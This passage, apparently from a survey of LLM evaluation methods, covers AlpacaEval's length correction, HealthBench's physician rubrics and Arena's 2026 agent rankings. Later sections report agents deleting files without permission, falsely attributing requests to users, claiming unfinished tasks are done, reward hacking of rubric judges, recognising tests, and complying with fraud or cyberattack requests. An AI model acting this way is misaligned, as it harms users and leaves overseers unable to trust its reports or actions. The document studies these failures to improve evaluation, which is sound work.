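In the real procedure, AlpacaEval estimates the difficulties γₓ once, from all the models on the leaderboard, and then fits the other numbers for each model separately. Adding a model therefore doesn't change the other models' scores, though it can under HELM Lite's mean win rate.

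The regression also includes a small penalty on large values of φ, to stop developers from raising a model's score by cutting its bad answers down to a few characters. Without the penalty, the regression would attribute those losses to shortness and predict a much better result at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues shortened GPT-4's answers this way, the raw win rate was 3.7% and the corrected one was 25.9%. The penalty lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%, which reduced the gain from the trick but did not eliminate it.

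The correction had large effects on the leaderboard of March 2024:

| Model | Average length in characters | Raw win rate | Corrected win rate | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 2,049 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% | up 5 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% | up 20 |
| Snorkel's version of Mistral | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% | down 8 |

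Snorkel's model had led the June version of GPT-4 by 19 points, and correcting for length erased that lead. Open models trained on preferences generally lost the most places in the ranking, which fits the suspicion that their developers had benefited from the judge's bias toward longer answers.

### How much of the length effect is left

Dubois and colleagues also applied the correction to the brief and verbose answers.

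| Model | Brief, raw | Brief, corrected | Ordinary, raw | Ordinary, corrected | Verbose, raw | Verbose, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 23.0% | 18.3% | 23.7% | 24.6% | 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 18.2% | 15.7% | 25.3% | 24.4% | 30.3% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4% | 21.6% | 15.8% | 30.2% | 23.2% | 33.8% |

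The correction worked almost perfectly for Mixtral and removed nearly all of GPT-4 Turbo's gain from verbosity. But GPT-4 Turbo still scored 8 points lower with brief answers than with its ordinary ones, and Claude 2.1 still gained 12 points by switching from brief to verbose answers. The penalty on φ may explain part of this. The brief answers may also have been worse because they left out something useful.

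*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) also found that length still affects win rates after the correction. One model's corrected win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending only on the length it was told to aim for. The paper argues that many requests have no well-defined ideal length, and that an evaluator should state a length limit in the instruction and check whether the model stays within it.

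The correction is also less reliable for a model whose answers are nearly always longer than the baseline's. In the invented example, the model never wrote an answer of equal length, so the 41% is extrapolated from longer ones. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that a sound estimate needs both long and short answers from every model, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. One model in that paper wrote answers that were on average 1,883 characters longer after training, and the paper warns that the model's corrected score may be wrong.

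### Is length worth nothing?

Comparing models at equal length makes sense if the extra text is padding, but if it contains something the reader wants, the correction unfairly lowers the model's score. The seven tips for smelly gym shoes, for example, would not fit into the two sentences of the shorter answer.

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) splits an answer's appeal into "desirability", meaning qualities such as correctness that don't depend on length, and "information mass", the amount of information in the answer, which depends on its length. The paper proposes comparing each answer with a baseline answer of similar length. This replaces the regression's prediction with a real comparison, but it assumes that the baseline model can write equally good answers at every length.

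Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that equal length is a simplifying assumption. A developer could reasonably use the corrected score to check that a new version isn't winning by padding its answers. The score is harder to defend as a measure of which model's answers people should prefer, since users get the answers at their actual length.

### Agreement with the Arena as proof

The main evidence for the correction is that it brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to the Arena's. Across 38 models, the Spearman correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The p-value for the improvement was 0.07, so it isn't significant at the usual 5% level. Two simpler corrections reached 0.95 and 0.96.

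The correlation of 0.98 was easier to reach because the 38 models varied widely in quality. LMSYS (2024) tested 20 top models and measured a correlation of 0.91 for length-controlled AlpacaEval, about the same for MT-Bench, and 0.94 for Arena-Hard. LMSYS created Arena-Hard, so it had an interest in the comparison.

The Arena is also a questionable standard. Dubois and colleagues call it a "silver standard" and concede that its voters may focus on surface features and overlook facts. When the voters and the judge both accept a confident error, the benchmark's correlation with the Arena goes up, and a benchmark that copied every fault of the voters would reach a correlation of 1.

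Arena voters also favour long answers, which is why the Arena later introduced style control. Yet removing the effect of length from the judge's verdicts moved its ranking closer to theirs, presumably because the judge had favoured length more than the voters did, or because the leaderboard had attracted models tuned to exploit that preference. Either explanation would justify giving length less credit, but the higher correlation does not show that length should get none.

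### One baseline for every model

AlpacaEval compares every model with a single baseline, so a new model needs only 805 comparisons however many others are on the leaderboard. However, the ranking depends on that baseline. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4 Turbo compare 20 models on AlpacaEval's instructions and found that different baselines gave different rankings. Comparing every model with every other raised the Spearman correlation with the Arena only slightly, from 0.950 to 0.964, and required many more comparisons, since 20 models form 190 pairs.

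The baseline's strength matters too. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tried each of 22 recent models as the baseline on Arena-Hard's newer prompts. The strongest, OpenAI's o3, beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and those comparisons give almost no information about how the others rank. Mid-ranked models made the best baselines, and the researchers found the same on AlpacaEval's instructions. GPT-4 Turbo was the top model on AlpacaEval's leaderboard in March 2024, so it was a poor choice of baseline by this standard.

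Their rankings also agreed much less with the Arena's than the figure of 0.98 suggests. They measured agreement with Kendall's correlation, the share of model pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders. With one judge, it averaged 0.48 over the 22 baselines, so about 74% of pairs were in the same order. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the correlation for AlpacaEval was 0.82, or 91% of pairs. The prompts and judges differed, but the newer models were probably also harder to tell apart.

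### A high score without an answer

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% for a fixed output unrelated to the instructions. A high score from a model judge therefore doesn't prove that a model answered the questions. The correlation with the Arena doesn't rule out such cheating, because it describes models whose developers submitted real answers. Anyone who relies on such a score should read a sample of the answers, especially when the developer gains from a high rank. AlpacaEval's documentation advises against using the benchmark for important decisions such as whether to release a model, partly because it doesn't measure safety.

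### Use in 2026

Developers can no longer run the standard version of AlpacaEval 2.0. Its judge was the GPT-4 Turbo version gpt-4-1106-preview, which OpenAI shut down on March 26, 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page. The instructions and the baseline's stored answers are still available, so developers can use another judge.

Many papers use AlpacaEval, mostly to compare training methods for small models. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) used GPT-4.1 mini as the judge and compared each model with its own version before training. *Accelerating LLM Inference via Vector Index Based Output Embeddings* (2026) used GPT-5 Nano to check whether a faster way of running a model made its answers worse. Five small models run this way had length-corrected win rates of 45.9% to 49.1% against their normal versions. Such papers all report AlpacaEval results, but these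 are not comparable with one another or with the old leaderboard.

*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026), which used GPT-4o as the judge, warns that the correlation of 0.98 applies only to the default judge and baseline. It also explains that AlpacaEval's standard error for a corrected win rate covers uncertainty from fitting the regression but not from the choice of instructions. In the paper's results, this standard error was at most 0.26 points, while that of the raw win rate was up to 1.9. A reader who relied on the smaller number would mistake many chance differences for real ones.

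Arena-Hard has taken over much of AlpacaEval's role. When LMSYS introduced it in 2024, a run cost about $25, compared with $10 for AlpacaEval, but its prompts were harder. According to *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026), Arena-Hard's second version can also correct for answer length, through a built-in option that adds relative length to the Bradley-Terry model. With this option, the paper's own method scored 17.3 on hard prompts instead of 20.4.

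*Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) uses the length-controlled win rate to judge translations. The assumption of equal length is easier to accept for translation, because the source text largely determines how long a good translation should be. The corrected and raw win rates differed by only 1 to 2 points.

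## HealthBench: separate criteria for each conversation

For every instruction, AlpacaEval's judge makes one broad judgment about which of two answers is better. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, uses many narrow criteria instead. Each of its 5,000 health conversations has its own list of criteria from physicians. The tested model writes the next reply, and a model judge, GPT-4.1, decides whether the reply meets each criterion.

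According to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, a language model generated most of the conversations, and OpenAI filtered them for relevance and realism before the physicians wrote criteria. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. The physicians came from 60 countries, and the conversations cover 26 specialties and 49 languages, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

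Each conversation belongs to one of seven themes: emergency referrals, asking for missing context, global health, health data tasks, adapting to the user's expertise, responding under uncertainty, and depth of response. Each criterion belongs to one of five axes: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality, and instruction following.

HealthBench also has two subsets. HealthBench Consensus covers 3,671 conversations and uses only 34 general criteria that several physicians validated. HealthBench Hard consists of 1,000 conversations that the leading models of the time handled badly.

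### One conversation and its score

A criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A negative criterion describes a fault, so a reply "meets" it by committing the fault. The score is

Score = (points of all the criteria met) / (sum of the positive points)

In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tested DR. INFO, a clinical assistant from their own company, Synduct. In one conversation, a clinician describes a haemophilia patient with a large joint bleed. The patient has received the missing clotting factor, but their blood pressure is still dropping.

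| Criterion | Value | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to call for help within the first one or two sentences | +10 | No | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to call emergency help | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| Mentions fluid resuscitation | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| Recommends factor replacement with a specific dose | +8 | No | 0 |

The total is −3 out of a possible 25, or −0.12, which the paper's scoring procedure raises to 0. If the reply had opened by telling the clinician to call the rapid response team, it would have scored 17/25, or 0.68. The reply loses 20 points for leaving out that one sentence because the omission fails the first criterion and triggers the second. This penalty is harsh, but rating a reply that overlooks an emergency as "mostly helpful" would be worse.

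### How well the judge and the physicians agree

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses the data that OpenAI collected to validate the judge. The data contain 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians, usually two for each pairing of a reply with a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They marked 77% of the criteria as met, so chance alone would produce disagreement in about 35% of cases, and Cohen's kappa is only about 0.36. On MT-Bench, two people agreed on 81% of comparisons, excluding ties, where chance alone would produce 50% agreement. Narrow criteria therefore don't guarantee high agreement, although medical questions may also be harder to judge.

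GPT-4.1's grading had a macro F1 of 0.709 when compared with physicians' grading. Macro F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding the criteria that a reply meets and one for finding those it doesn't. A judge that marked every criterion as met would score about 0.44. When OpenAI compared physicians with one another, their macro F1 ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the theme, so GPT-4.1 did about as well as a physician.

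These figures cover only the 34 consensus criteria, not the thousands that physicians wrote for single conversations. A criterion such as "mentions fluid resuscitation" is probably easier to judge than a general one. Results from *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark with expert criteria for professional tasks, are somewhat reassuring. GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts about as well as two experts agreed with each other, with an average kappa of 0.605 compared with 0.589.

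Little of the disagreement came from some physicians being stricter than others, since differences between individual physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in verdicts. Missing information mattered more. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases when the conversation was ambiguous or lacked context, in 13.4% when only the medical evidence was uncertain, and in 13.2% when neither applied. More detailed conversations might therefore raise agreement, but they would no longer test whether a model asks for missing context. The theme that tests this had the most disagreement, at 30.0%. Emergency referrals had 25.8%, which is a concern because many points can depend on them.

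Agreement with physicians also doesn't rule out mistakes that the grader shares with the models it grades. Girish Nadkarni of the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai warned at the launch that the grading "may hide errors shared by both model and grader", as quoted in OrthoAtlanta's *OpenAI Releases HealthBench Dataset to Test AI in Health Care*. The concern is greater when a company uses its own model to grade its products.

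### What the total hides

DR. INFO scored 0.68 overall on HealthBench Hard. By axis, it scored 0.75 for communication, 0.73 for accuracy, 0.71 for instruction following, 0.62 for context and 0.58 for completeness. Its replies were better written than they were complete, and a clinician reading them might not notice what was missing. The company tested its own product, so the differences between axes are more informative than its lead over competitors.

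An average can also hide occasional bad replies. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that worst-case performance on HealthBench was a third lower than average performance. At that rate, a model with an average score of 0.60 would have a worst-case score of 0.40. The worst score tends to fall as more replies are sampled, so the drop is hard to interpret without knowing how many were sampled. The drop still matters to patients, who usually see one reply and can't tell whether it is good. The haemophilia case shows how a single omission could cause such a drop.

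### Scores since the launch, and the length penalty

At the launch, OpenAI said its latest models outperformed doctors on the benchmark. GPT-4o scored 0% on HealthBench Hard when OpenAI created the test, and later models reached about 40%, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Universal Medical Intelligence*. For other companies' models, Ravichandran and colleagues list scores of 0.23 for Grok 3, 0.19 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.02 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

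Some of the later progress came from writing more. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) acknowledges that longer answers have more opportunities to meet positive criteria, and introduces a penalty. For an answer of ℓ characters,

Adjusted score = score − p × (ℓ − 2,000) / 500

On a scale from 0 to 100, p is 2.99 for the full benchmark, 3.92 for HealthBench Hard and 0.20 for HealthBench Consensus. OpenAI estimated these values by running several of its own models at different levels of verbosity. On HealthBench Hard, a 4,000-character answer loses about 16 points, while an answer below 2,000 characters gains points.

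The table combines scores from that document and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). GPT-5.5 has the same scores in both, so the two sets of scores are probably comparable. The last column is for HealthBench Professional, a newer benchmark of clinicians' tasks, for which p is 1.47.

| Model | HealthBench, unadjusted | Average length in characters | HealthBench, adjusted | Professional, adjusted |
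|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.1 | 2,904 | 57.7 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.2 | 4,222 | 50.9 | 39.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.7 | 2,645 | 56.8 | 45.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.7 | 2,275 | 54.0 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 1,764 | 57.0 | 60.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 1,760 | 58.3 | 64.7 |

GPT-5.1 ranks first without the penalty and last with it. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the adjusted score rose by only 0.6 points on HealthBench but by 18.5 on HealthBench Professional. OpenAI believes that HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling" for the best models, and recommends HealthBench Professional, the newer benchmark, for measuring further progress. GPT-6 Astra scored 36.6 on HealthBench Hard but 95.5 on HealthBench Consensus, so the general criteria hardly distinguish current models either.

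Scores from different evaluators don't always match. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (November 2026) gives GPT-5.6 Sol an adjusted score of 41.2 on HealthBench Hard, while OpenAI reports 33.1. The answers had nearly the same average length in both cases, so the gap probably comes from the judge or the model's settings. The same report gives Claude Opus 5 a score of 32.0 and its own model, KMed-31B, 25.3. KMed-31B's answers averaged about 4,100 characters, which implies an unadjusted score of about 42, 3 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol's 39. Adjusting for length puts KMed-31B 16 points behind.

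### Do the extra words deserve points?

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that all six judges tested tended to give higher scores to longer answers to the same question, with median correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. But two families of models both scored about 0.87, even though one averaged about 230 characters per answer and the other about 520. The paper concludes that length is a proxy for completeness, because an answer that covers more criteria is usually both longer and better. However, the family with shorter answers may have been more capable, and might have scored higher if the judges didn't favor length. OpenAI's method avoids this problem by varying the verbosity of the same models.

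Length also affects judgments made without separate criteria. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, which used medical questions, doubling an answer's length was associated with a higher rubric score and a rise of 1.31 places in judges' rankings.

The length penalty has weaknesses. AlpacaEval estimates the effect of length separately for each model, while HealthBench applies a single rate, derived from OpenAI's models, to every model. Developers can also tailor their models' answers to the penalty. *MDIA* (2026) describes a medical system that combines several AI agents and was told to write 2,000 to 3,000 characters. Its answers on HealthBench Professional shrank from an average of 4,383 characters to 2,789, and its score rose. The smaller penalty alone adds about 4.7 points. Readers may well prefer the shorter answers, but the system's answers below 2,000 characters had the lowest rubric scores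 because they left out things the criteria required.

### Whose priorities the points express

The physicians chose both the criteria and their points, and the points can determine which of two replies scores higher. In the haemophilia case, a reply that recommends fluids and a specific dose but no call for help gets 7 + 8 − 10 = 5 points, or 0.20. A reply that only says to call for help gets 10 points, or 0.40. If every criterion were worth one point, positive or negative, both replies would score 1/3. The physicians' weighting seems right here. Anyone who disagrees can change the points and recalculate the scores, which is impossible with a vote because the voter's priorities are unstated.

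Adding points also lets a reply make up for a serious gap by meeting many minor criteria. *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese medical benchmark with 30 criteria per case, limits this by giving no credit to an answer that meets fewer than 10. But this threshold counts all criteria equally, so an answer can reach it without meeting the essential one.

The authors' medical assumptions are harder to correct for. A doctor in a rural clinic may have no rapid response team to call, and treatment guidelines differ between countries. Recruiting physicians from 60 countries and including a global health theme should help, but an average over all conversations can still hide poor advice for one region. Nadkarni called for subgroup analyses and wider human review before anyone uses the benchmark to support claims about safety. Borgohain and Mariathas also cite a proposal to base evaluations on official clinical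 guidelines rather than expert opinion. This would make the source of each criterion clear, although guidelines don't cover everything a patient might ask.

### Separate criteria or an overall choice?

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, compared rubric scoring with pairwise comparison. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers to 30 legal tasks, under instructions to be excellent, good or intermediate in qualities such as analytical depth and nuance. For each task, a lawyer either scored three answers with an expert-written rubric or compared them in pairs. The 51 lawyers made about 1,500 judgments of each kind.

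| | Rubric scores | Pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
| Better answer came out ahead | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Correlation with the intended order, after pooling judgments | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Median time per judgment | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes |

The rubric was little better than chance at identifying the better of two answers. The two answers received the same points in about three quarters of single-criterion comparisons. Eight model judges also identified the better answer more often by choosing between the two directly than by using rubric scores.

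This result is weaker evidence against rubrics than it looks. The better answers were usually longer, so Yang and colleagues rewrote the weaker ones to be longer than the better ones and asked lawyers to compare them again. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length. Without that portion, the lawyers' 66.9% would fall to about 56%, barely above the rubric's result. Length may be part of what makes a legal analysis good, but the pairwise choices can't show whether it is. The rubrics also came from an existing benchmark and were not designed to measure depth or nuance, so some of the failure may be specific to these rubrics.

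Separate criteria can make judges more consistent. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), which tests AI research assistants, replacing three possible verdicts per criterion with yes or no raised agreement between people and model judges, measured by macro F1, by about 0.20, to between 0.72 and 0.76. Part of this gain comes from having fewer possible verdicts, as it did when MT-Bench excluded ties.

However, model judges can agree with one another and still be wrong. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) found that giving model judges only a shared rubric structure restored 62% of their total agreement, and concluded that they often rely on shared surface features. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying rubrics made model judges agree more with one another but not with people. The evidence favours using pairwise choices to rank answers by overall quality, and criteria to identify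 what an answer lacks.

### Training a model to meet the criteria

If developers use the score as a reward in reinforcement learning, a model may learn to collect points without giving better answers, by exploiting the judge's errors or gaps in the criteria. For example, the haemophilia rubric awards 8 points for a specific dose and, read literally, doesn't require the dose to be correct.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a test for whether a model is learning to exploit its judge. Every 20 training steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the model's answers to unfamiliar tasks. If the training judge marks more and more criteria as met that the stronger judge marks as unmet, the model is probably exploiting the training judge. Because both judges use the same criteria, the test can't detect faults that the criteria don't cover.

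*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested for such faults by comparing a trained model with its original version. Strong judges preferred the trained model when they used the rubric and the original when they judged overall quality without it. Checking the criteria better during training reduced this preference for the original but did not eliminate it. The paper warns that a model can gain points while becoming less precise, relevant or concise. This is the best evidence against treating a rubric score as a measure of quality once developers have trained a model on that rubric, although the judges' overall preferences may also be biased.

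Training on criteria doesn't always make answers longer. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that rewards based on human-written health rubrics shortened a model's answers from 683 to 425 tokens on average, and that the paper's own method shortened them to 364. It cautions that short answers can still involve other shortcuts.

### Writing criteria once or collecting votes every time

Criteria are expensive to write but can be reused for any number of models. If a physician needs five minutes per criterion and earns $125 an hour, the rate Yang and colleagues used for most of their lawyers' time, HealthBench's 48,562 criteria would cost about $506,000. At the same rate, a lawyer's choice between two responses costs $4. Detecting that one model wins 56% of the time against another takes about 730 choices, or $2,900, for each new pair of models. The criteria would cost less than these choices after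 roughly 175 pairs, which is a lot for one company but not for a public benchmark that many developers use.

This calculation depends on a model judge applying the criteria. If each verdict takes 1,500 tokens of input, one run of HealthBench costs about $10 with GPT-4o mini as the judge and $360 with Claude Opus 4.6, not counting output. Human graders would cost far more. In *LexRubric* (2026), a legal benchmark, experts charged about $1.50 to score each answer. At that rate, scoring 5,000 answers would cost $7,500. The model judge's verdicts in *LexRubric* matched the experts' on 79% of the criteria.

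Criteria also become outdated. OpenAI was recommending a successor to HealthBench 16 months after releasing it, and a new set of conversations needs new criteria. The Arena doesn't have to pay its volunteer voters, but few of them could tell whether a haemophilia patient needs a rapid response team.

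## Arena in 2026: measuring agents' behaviour

In 2026 Arena began ranking models by what they do as well as by which answers people prefer. In July it launched a leaderboard that also takes factual accuracy into account, which votes measure poorly. The larger change was in how it evaluates agents. An agent is a language model combined with software, called a harness, that lets it run commands, search the web and write files over many steps. Arena does not use paired votes for agent tasks because comparing two agents that have each built a website takes much longer than the minute or two needed to read two answers side by side.

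### Agent Mode

In Agent Mode, which Arena began ranking on June 4, 2026, each visitor works with a single agent, which runs on a model that the site picks at random and does not name. Visitors gave these agents 160,480 tasks in one week, according to Arena's (2026) method post. Writing code was the most common kind of task (17.5%), followed by research (10.8%) and planning (10.6%). The agent used no tools in about a quarter of sessions, so some of those sessions were probably ordinary chats.

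The first ranking combined five measures, which Arena calls signals. By November there were four.

| Signal in June | What counts | Evidence | In November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last click on a task is "approve" | Clicks | Renamed Task Completion |
| Praise vs. complaint | Messages of praise outnumber complaints | User's words | Kept |
| Steerability | The user accepts the fix after correcting the agent | User's words | Kept |
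| Bash recovery | How few further commands the agent needs after its own mistake | Activity log | Renamed Bash Reliability |
| Tool hallucination | The agent calls a tool that does not exist (a failure) | Activity log | No longer in the ranking |

Most of these signals, like the labels in ABC-Eval, describe something specific. A program can detect a call to a nonexistent tool without any judgment. The other signals require more interpretation, such as deciding whether "fine, leave it" is praise, or whether the agent or its environment caused an error. The June post does not explain what makes these decisions.

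Some definitions have also shifted. According to its help page, updated on November 18, Arena (2026) now counts a correction as successful if the user accepts the new response, builds on it or redirects the agent. This is more lenient than the June definition. The page also describes Bash Reliability both as avoiding faulty commands and as needing few retries after one. A model that often issues faulty commands but fixes them immediately would do badly on the first measure and well on the second.

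### From sessions to a ranking

For each signal, Arena compares a model's average result with the average over all models, each weighted equally:

Net improvement = average result with this model − average result over all models

Suppose users approve 80% of model A's tasks, 70% of B's and 60% of C's. The average is 70%, so the scores are +10, 0 and −10 points. If model D joins with 90%, the average rises to 75% and A's score drops to +5, although A has not changed. A still leads B by 10 points. A new model cannot reverse the order of two others here, whereas it could under the mean win rate in HELM Lite.

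Arena averages the signals with equal weights to get the overall score. The June post doesn't explain how Arena makes a number of retries comparable with a percentage of approved tasks. Recent sessions count for more than old ones because the mix of models and tasks changes.

The best feature of this method is that the site assigns models at random. If people chose their own models, those with the hardest problems might pick the strongest model and make it look worse than it is. Random assignment gives every model about the same mix of opening requests, so Arena describes the scores as causal effects of using a particular model.

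That is reasonable for results that Arena can observe in every session, but several signals exist only in some sessions. Suppose models A and B receive the same tasks. A makes 100 mistakes, all on hard tasks, and fixes 60 after a correction. B makes the same 100 mistakes and also fixes 60, but makes another 100 on easy tasks and fixes 95 of those. B's steerability is 155/200, or 77.5%, while A's is 60%, even though B does nothing better than A. The measure of recovery after faulty commands has the same problem. Approvals could also mislead if, for example, satisfied users of one model tend to leave without clicking.

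When a response is likely to fail and break the session, Arena may switch to another model partway through. The help page does not explain how Arena counts these sessions. If Arena drops them, or credits the first model with the second model's work, unreliable models will look better than they are.

### How precise the scores are

According to the June post, every estimate will come with a 95% confidence interval. Its width depends on how many sessions produce a verdict. On August 13, Arena (2026) listed 1,793,983 sessions and 49 models, an average of about 36,600 per model. For a yes-or-no signal near 50%, each model's margin would be about 0.5 percentage points if every session gave a verdict, and 1.6 points if one in ten did. Claude Opus 5 scored +12.19% and GPT-5.6 Sol +10.86%. On a single signal, a gap of that size would be significant with the smaller margin but not with the larger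 one.

Arena later changed the scale. Its *Coding Index* (2026), a ranking for programming tasks dated November 22, covers 69 models and 1,064,228 sessions and gives scores of up to 1,487. The help page still describes scores as positive or negative, so it doesn't explain the conversion. The ranking shows no margins of error beside the scores. The words in brackets are the models' effort settings.

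| Model | Coding Index | Task Completion | Median cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1,487 | 1,338 | $33.11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) | 1,380 | 1,334 | $8.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Max) | 1,329 | 1,346 | $8.38 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | 1,327 | 1,303 | $4.55 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (Max) | 1,313 | 1,277 | $5.53 |

Fable 5.2 leads Opus 5.5 by 107 points overall but by only 4 on Task Completion, where Sonnet 5.5 is ahead of both. If the index is an equal average of the four signals, Fable's other three scores must average about 1,537, compared with 1,395 for Opus. Fable's users were hardly more likely than Opus's to confirm that a task was done, but Fable did much better on some combination of praise, corrections and faulty commands. On this evidence, someone who only wants finished tasks has little reason to pay almost four times as much for Fable.

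The costs apply to Arena's own harness. Arena tested 21 combinations of models and harnesses for coding and found that the choice of harness could change the cost considerably even when success rates were similar.

### The Alignment Index

On October 8, 2026, Arena launched a second ranking based on agent sessions, the Alignment Index. It covers 27 models and 90,000 sessions and tracks three kinds of failure.

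An unauthorized action, such as deleting files without permission, goes beyond what the user asked for or permitted. False attribution means attributing something to the user that contradicts the evidence, such as writing "I removed the tests, as you asked" to someone who had never mentioned them. Deceptive completion means claiming that an unfinished task is complete. In June, Arena had described a similar behaviour called "bluffing", in which an agent presents the result as complete when it could have pointed out that part of the work was missing.

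These faults are serious, and a vote can easily miss them, since a user who believes a false report of success may well click "approve". But the word "deceptive" suggests intent, while the definition on the help page requires only a false claim. An agent that overlooks a bug and honestly reports that the program works would seem to meet that definition.

The three failures also differ in how easy they are to detect. The activity log shows whether an agent deleted a file or ran the tests it claims to have run, but not whether a financial analysis is correct, and the user may not know that. It can also be unclear what a user has permitted, for example when someone says "clean up this folder".

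The help page describes each failure in one line. It omits whether people or a model label the sessions, how often the labels are wrong, and how the three failure rates are combined into one score. If a model labels the sessions, the choice of model matters, because Arena reported in September that model judges choose their own responses 70% more often than humans do.

The accuracy of the labels matters a lot when failures are rare. Suppose agents commit a certain failure in 1% of sessions, and the judge catches every case but also wrongly flags 2% of the other sessions. About two thirds of the flagged sessions would then be false alarms, and a model's rank could depend more on how often the judge wrongly flags it than on how often it misbehaves. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which applied a similar method to transcripts of coding agents, describes safeguards against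 this. Its model judge scored each transcript against a rubric that its developers had validated, taking particular care to avoid false alarms. The judge also marked "tough calls" and severe cases, such as destructive actions that are hard to reverse. Arena's published definition of an unauthorized action doesn't distinguish by severity, so it covers both an unrequested edit and a deleted database.

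Even if every label were correct, the failure rates would still be considerably uncertain. The 90,000 sessions average about 3,300 per model. If a model fails in 1% of its sessions, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.7% to 1.3%, and a test could not reliably distinguish a model that fails in 0.8% from one that fails in 1.2%.

Arena's launch summary lists GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest-scoring models and reports that alignment is improving from one generation to the next, but it gives no failure rates. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, places several OpenAI models near the top, Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth. Without failure rates, the ranking doesn't show whether the sixth-place model failed twice as often as the first-place model or about as often.

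### Do fixed tests stop working?

In the funding announcement that accompanied the index, Arena argued that fixed benchmarks fail once models detect that they are being tested, and that the world needs a neutral third party to check how AI behaves in real use.

There is good evidence for the first step. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that models could reliably tell alignment tests from ordinary use when asked to. This doesn't show that they always do so unasked, or that they behave differently when they do. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) at OpenAI also warn in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that prompts written for a test can be unrepresentative or recognizable, and they describe real conversations as a complementary source of evidence.

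"Complementary" seems right, because recognizing a test affects some qualities more than others. A model may behave honestly only when it suspects a test, but it can't solve a hard mathematics problem just by recognizing that it comes from a benchmark. Unlike live sessions, fixed tests also let designers plant a file that the agent must not touch, or set a task whose correct result they know, and then give every model exactly the same situation.

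Live sessions supply new tasks every day, and real users rarely write like test designers. But only the opening requests are comparable between models. After that, each user reacts to what the agent has done, so a model that misunderstands the first request will face different messages from one that understands it. A model could also, in principle, learn to recognize live use, because Agent Mode gives every model the same set of tools, which it could come to associate with Arena.

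Arena's newest measure, a safety ranking of 15 open-weight models published on December 3, 2026, is itself a fixed test. 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026) reports that Arena selected 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations, including requests for help with cyberattacks, fraud and privacy violations. Each model received every request five times in a sandbox without internet access, and other models judged whether it had helped.

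On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small did so in 3.6%, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro in 8.4% and MiniMax's M3.1 Flash in 44.2%. Compliance was higher for fraud (18.9%) than for cyberattacks (11.6%).

Over five attempts, the average rose to 28.8%, and MiniMax's rate rose to 68.3%. These figures probably show the share of requests that succeeded at least once in five separate runs, since nobody followed up on a refusal. The news report instead interprets the increase as models giving in under repeated pressure. If MiniMax's model had a 44.2% chance of complying with each request on each attempt, it would have carried out about 95% of them at least once (1 − 0.558⁵). The actual figure is much lower, so the model must have refused some kinds of request fairly consistently.

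Models that started by calling a tool complied in 26.9% of runs, compared with 2.1% for those that started by writing a reply. In 29.5% of cases, a model refused only after taking some action. An evaluator who read only the final message would have counted those cases as safe.

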